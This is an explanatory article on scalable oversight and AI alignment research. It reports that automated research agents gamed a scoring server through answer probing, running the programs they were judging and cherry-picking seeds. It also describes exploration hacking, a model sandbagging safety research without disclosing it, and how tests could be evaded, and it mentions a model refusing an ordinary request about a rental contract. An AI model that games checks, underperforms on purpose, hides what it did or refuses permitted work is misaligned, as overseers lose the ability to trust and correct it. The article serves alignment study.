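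Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a different rough starting direction, and they shared findings and code. They could submit predictions to a server that returned only a PGR score. Their best method recovered 97% of the performance gap after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human figure.

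Several of the methods decide which of the teacher's labels to trust by comparing them with the student's internal representation of the examples. One method trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit that representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label. It recovered 75%. This way of selecting examples resembles the condition in the theorem, where a mistake can be detected from its correctly labelled neighbours.

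The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, and so learned which ones worked.
- Some changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answer.
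- Some trained many copies with different random settings, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. No researcher had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The agents could also submit as many times as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test questions. The 97% may therefore overstate how well the best method works on new data.

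Results on other tasks are a better guide. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The better one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where the human result was about half that. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on coding, where the initial guesses it relied on were much less accurate.

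A test on a larger model was less successful. Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and performance improved by half a percentage point, which could be noise. The method corrects doubtful labels using the student's own preference between two replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers had tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better.

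The agents could improve only because the server calculated their score from correct labels. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, applied such agents to ten other problems that public tests already measure, including deception and sycophancy. Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method could eventually train agents to judge research that has no such score. That method would have to transfer more reliably than the ones the agents have found.

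## Would these methods work on models more capable than any expert?

Nobody knows, and researchers disagree about how likely they are to work. Researchers can score an oversight method only on questions where they already have the right answers, so they have to guess how it would perform on work that no person can check. Irving, who helped invent the debate method, thinks the leading AI companies' current approach could work, but he sees no strong argument that it will.

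### Will good behaviour carry over?

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Irving roughly guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all train their models to have a good character, use models to help supervise models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. This approach relies on good behaviour generalising from work that people can check to work that they can't.

Irving says he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this when both worked at OpenAI, around 2018. As Irving remembers it, Amodei expected that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Amodei may have changed his mind since.

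Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who writes as evhub (2025), is less hopeful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he considers most current models "pretty well aligned", and he would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a typical person would reach. But he is still very worried about future models.

Experiments in which training one trait changed others give some support to the hopeful view. Irving cites a study in which researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, and it also began to praise dictators. He says a recent OpenAI paper found that good behaviour learned in training can spread in the same way. Models seem to learn from human writing which traits go together. But a superintelligent model would differ from any person, so Irving expects these links to change as models improve, and he says nobody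 understands how.

His doubts come partly from training models himself. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mostly answered factual questions and had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems.

Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and a better one might have applied the rule to poems too. Irving accepts that generalisation may improve with capability, but he thinks developers rely on it too much. He recently asked Claude Fable about his rental contract, and it refused to help because it flagged the request as a possible cyberattack or something similar. One refusal is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it shows that a very capable model can still apply a rule where it doesn't belong.

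Irving's main reason for doubt is that the good behaviour seen so far comes from models that were below human level in many ways, so people could usually tell good work from bad. Under those conditions, an honest model can look the same as one that says what people will accept, as the two reporters do in the diamond example.

Once models are more capable than any expert, they will be doing much of the supervising, and Irving thinks the outcome may depend on how good they are at the start. A fairly good model could help make its successor better, while a worse one could pass on its faults. Suppose each model's rate of bad behaviour is ten times the square of its predecessor's. A rate of 5% then falls to 2.5% and, one model later, to about 0.6%, but a rate of 15% rises to 22.5% and then to about 51%. The dividing line in this example is 10%. Nobody knows where it is for real training methods,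 and Irving says some methods may lead to bad behaviour however good the first model is.

### Mistakes that developers can't correct

Developers could try to fix these problems as they appear, as they do with other faults. Irving thinks this works much better for capability than for alignment. People eventually notice when a training method produces a weak model and change the method, but they may not get the chance to change one that produces a capable model with the wrong goals.

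He imagines that each kind of failure happens 20% of the time. Over five generations of superintelligent models, a company would expect one weak model, which it could replace. But its chance of avoiding a disastrous alignment failure in all five would be only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The opposing view is that today's models already outperform people at some tasks, so developers are getting practice at the problem before it becomes dangerous. Irving gives this argument some weight, but less than people at the companies do. He points out that developers have tried very hard to get rid of reward hacking, yet the models they release still do it.

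Current models may also be too limited to show how debate would fail. Irving says their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. This could be one reason extra rounds added so little in many of the debate experiments. A superintelligent debater would presumably not have this limitation, so those experiments can't show what it would do in a long debate.

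Irving wants researchers to design small experiments around the obstacles they expect later, and to study mathematical models of systems that don't exist yet. His organisation, Resolution, is betting heavily on mathematical theory, which he says the companies hardly do. He favours theory partly because AI can speed it up, since a computer can check a proof. But a correct proof about a simplified model helps only if the model includes whatever would go wrong in practice.

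### Can an AI teach its judge which ideas are good?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more pessimistic than Irving. When the two debated at a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Yudkowsky also co-wrote an introduction to MIRI's position, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* states that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction.

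His objection to training AI on human judgments of alignment research uses the example of an essay contest. A foundation asks for essays on what it gets wrong about AI risk, and its judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thought. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays. Collecting more verdicts would only make it better at this, so it's unclear how the foundation could get an AI with better ideas than its own.

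One reply is to train the AI on how people improve their views instead of on the views they hold now. Developers would check whether it responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. They would then let it think for much longer than any person could, doing the equivalent of many years of work by a careful group of researchers. This resembles Carlsmith's suggestion of training an AI to imitate a trusted expert. The approach assumes that the AI isn't deceiving its developers and that its goals don't change while it thinks.

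Someone still has to decide which responses to evidence are sensible. The judges in the contest would probably also find it sensible for an AI to dismiss an alarming result. Developers could instead train the AI's reasoning on problems with checkable answers, but then they would be relying on that skill to carry over to alignment research, where answers are harder to check.

Debate offers a different answer, because a judge who would never find a flaw may recognise it when someone points it out. Irving illustrates this with Robert Moses, who drafted bills for New York's state government. Some contained trick clauses that gave Moses power, and nobody noticed them until the bills had passed. Irving argues that the trick would have failed if an opponent as skilled as Moses had read the bills. The legislators would only have needed to understand the clauses once someone showed them.

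A bad argument about AI risk may have no such clause. It could rest on many small judgments of what is plausible that each look reasonable to a judge who already likes the conclusion. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate was no better than a single consultant at correcting people who were confidently wrong, which gives some reason for concern.

However, training can work even with judges who are often wrong, as long as they prefer the better of two essays slightly more than half the time after a debate, say 55%, and their errors are independent. If they prefer it only 45% of the time, as can happen when most of them share a mistake, more verdicts make the wrong result more certain. Yudkowsky's example describes judges who are wrong more often than not, so debate would help only if it made them right more than half the time.

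Another worry is that a capable enough debater might find a way to win without arguing, such as by tampering with the judge's computer. A debater that plans well enough to do valuable research might also plan well enough to do that. But people often try hard to win an argument without considering every possible way to win, and an AI might do the same. Researchers don't yet know whether training would produce a debater that looks for such ways to win.

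### How good does oversight have to be?

Oversight would not have to work on every future model if it worked for long enough for AI to help find a solution. Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises the views that Christiano, another inventor of debate, gave in a November 2026 interview. Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out how to do so while they are rapidly improving.

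Christiano estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues at its current pace. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within about a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best. If AI improves as quickly at research, developers may have only a short period in which models are good enough to help but still weak enough to supervise.

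Using several approaches could improve the odds. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of success and were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 78%. If they would all succeed or fail together, the chance would stay at 40%. Irving argues that obfuscated arguments could defeat every kind of scalable oversight, which makes independence doubtful. Developers would also have to recognise which approach had worked.

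### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving (2025), work out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. They consider an AI slightly better than people at AI research, and ask how a company could be confident that the AI won't sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

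The AI works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, does one or two weeks of human work in perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A separate copy, which can't run code, discusses research ideas with staff. Neither copy receives questions that involve value judgments.

The argument needs four claims to be true.

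| Claim | Planned support | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can | Training has levelled off, and the AI has not held back | An AI that deliberately avoids some winning strategies |
| An AI that debates this well gives correct answers almost every time | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of human judges | Judges' systematic errors, and conclusions that small changes can overturn |
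| Its error rate stays low in use | The company keeps training it through debate | Uses in which one mistake is disastrous |
| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Isolation, resets and extra checks | A route to harm that nobody thought of |

The threat to the first claim is called exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could protect a habit by never trying the alternative. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest continuing to train one debater while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, the fixed debater was probably not holding back. They have several such ideas but acknowledge that nobody knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap.

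For the second claim, they compare a debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. The full process would take far too long to run, but a good debate should reach the same answer by following only one line of argument. A developer would therefore have to show that the debate reaches the same answer as the full process and that this answer is correct.

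The full process could itself be wrong. An AI may have learned something from thousands of examples that it can't defend step by step. A false argument may also use a word in different senses in different places, and no judge would notice if each saw only one part. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which doesn't include it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a proof for prover-estimator debate, which assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that this assumption holds and left that part of the safety case blank. They expect human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to get right. A company could test its judges on mathematics, where the answers are known, but the judges might make different mistakes on research questions.

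Later experiments show that the second claim may be hard to satisfy. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic stopped confirming correct solutions because it earned more reward by objecting. The rules differed from those in the safety case, but the result shows that an AI can get better at winning debates without becoming more honest.

### When a few mistakes are acceptable

The last two claims depend on the stakes being low. Buhl and colleagues use a definition by Christiano, in which ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is how long the AI runs before the company retrains it. The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at risk. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with using an aligned AI, could be kept to the order of

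ρk√T

Going from 10,000 decisions to 1 million multiplies the total loss by only 10, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But if one decision could destroy the company, ρ is so large that the formula's result is not reassuring.

Suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions while answering a question and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or about 10. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, where the AI chooses its mistakes to do as much damage as possible. The company would then be safe if serious harm took 50 coordinated actions, but not if it took one.

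The final paper could do harm by itself, so it gets an extra check. The company trains a version of the AI to assess papers, runs several debates about the paper, and uses the paper only if it passes every one. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, about 1 in 3,000 false papers would pass five debates. But if every debate missed the same flaw for the same reason, repeating the debate would not help.

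Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument this way, though they expect better techniques to help. Even a complete argument would cover only a slightly superhuman AI in an isolated data centre. An AI that acts freely in the world could do serious harm with a single action, before anyone could retrain it.

### An AI judge that doesn't try

Most tests of AI judges assume that the judge is performing as well as it can. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #194*).

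This finding is about models doing research, but companies want to use the same kind of model to judge research too. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 80% of serious flaws in ordinary papers but only 50% in safety papers, because it puts less effort into reviewing them. Out of 100 flawed safety papers, it would approve 50 instead of the expected 20. A company that had tested the reviewer only on ordinary papers would have no reason to suspect this.

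Debate might help, since an opponent gains by finding a flaw that the first AI didn't mention. But if both debaters are copies of a model that is reluctant to do safety research, both may hold back. With exploration hacking, the model would hold back during the training meant to make it honest, which would be even harder to notice.

### Training a model for oversight

If general-purpose models can't be trusted to judge other models, developers could train one specifically for this work. The research organisation Transluce proposed this in July 2026. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan for an assistant that answers questions about a particular AI, such as whether it hides its abilities or has a goal it wouldn't admit to.

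The assistant would turn each question into a short computer program that runs an experiment on the AI. One example, a test for sandbagging, has a model write 20 tasks of a certain kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems. The program gives each task to the AI twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average is more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

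Transluce would run a huge number of such programs, many based on published research, and train the assistant to predict some of their results from others. It might learn, for instance, which kinds of task produce a gap of more than 1.5 points. Transluce would then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to teach the assistant to find rarer cases, and further training to teach it to answer questions in plain language.

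Running the program supplies the correct answer, so the assistant would not learn from people's opinions about the AI. Steinhardt concludes that the training data can never be "wrong". People could also check the assistant's answers by running the programs themselves. To test for the problem that OpenAI found, a similar program could describe the same task as safety research in one version and capability research in the other.

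A program can run correctly and still measure the wrong thing. In the sandbagging example, the AI might recognise an evaluation even without the label, so it would do equally badly both times and the program would find no gap. The ratings also come from an AI judge, and if that judge prefers confident replies, the program will measure a difference in confidence and the assistant will learn to predict that instead of skill.

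Steinhardt hypothesizes that programs of this kind can express any well-defined question about oversight. He shows how this would work for many examples, but the plan has not yet produced an assistant that people can test. The plan is best suited to questions about how an existing model behaves. It is harder to write a program that tests whether a new alignment idea will work on a much more capable model, because nobody has that model to run the experiment on.
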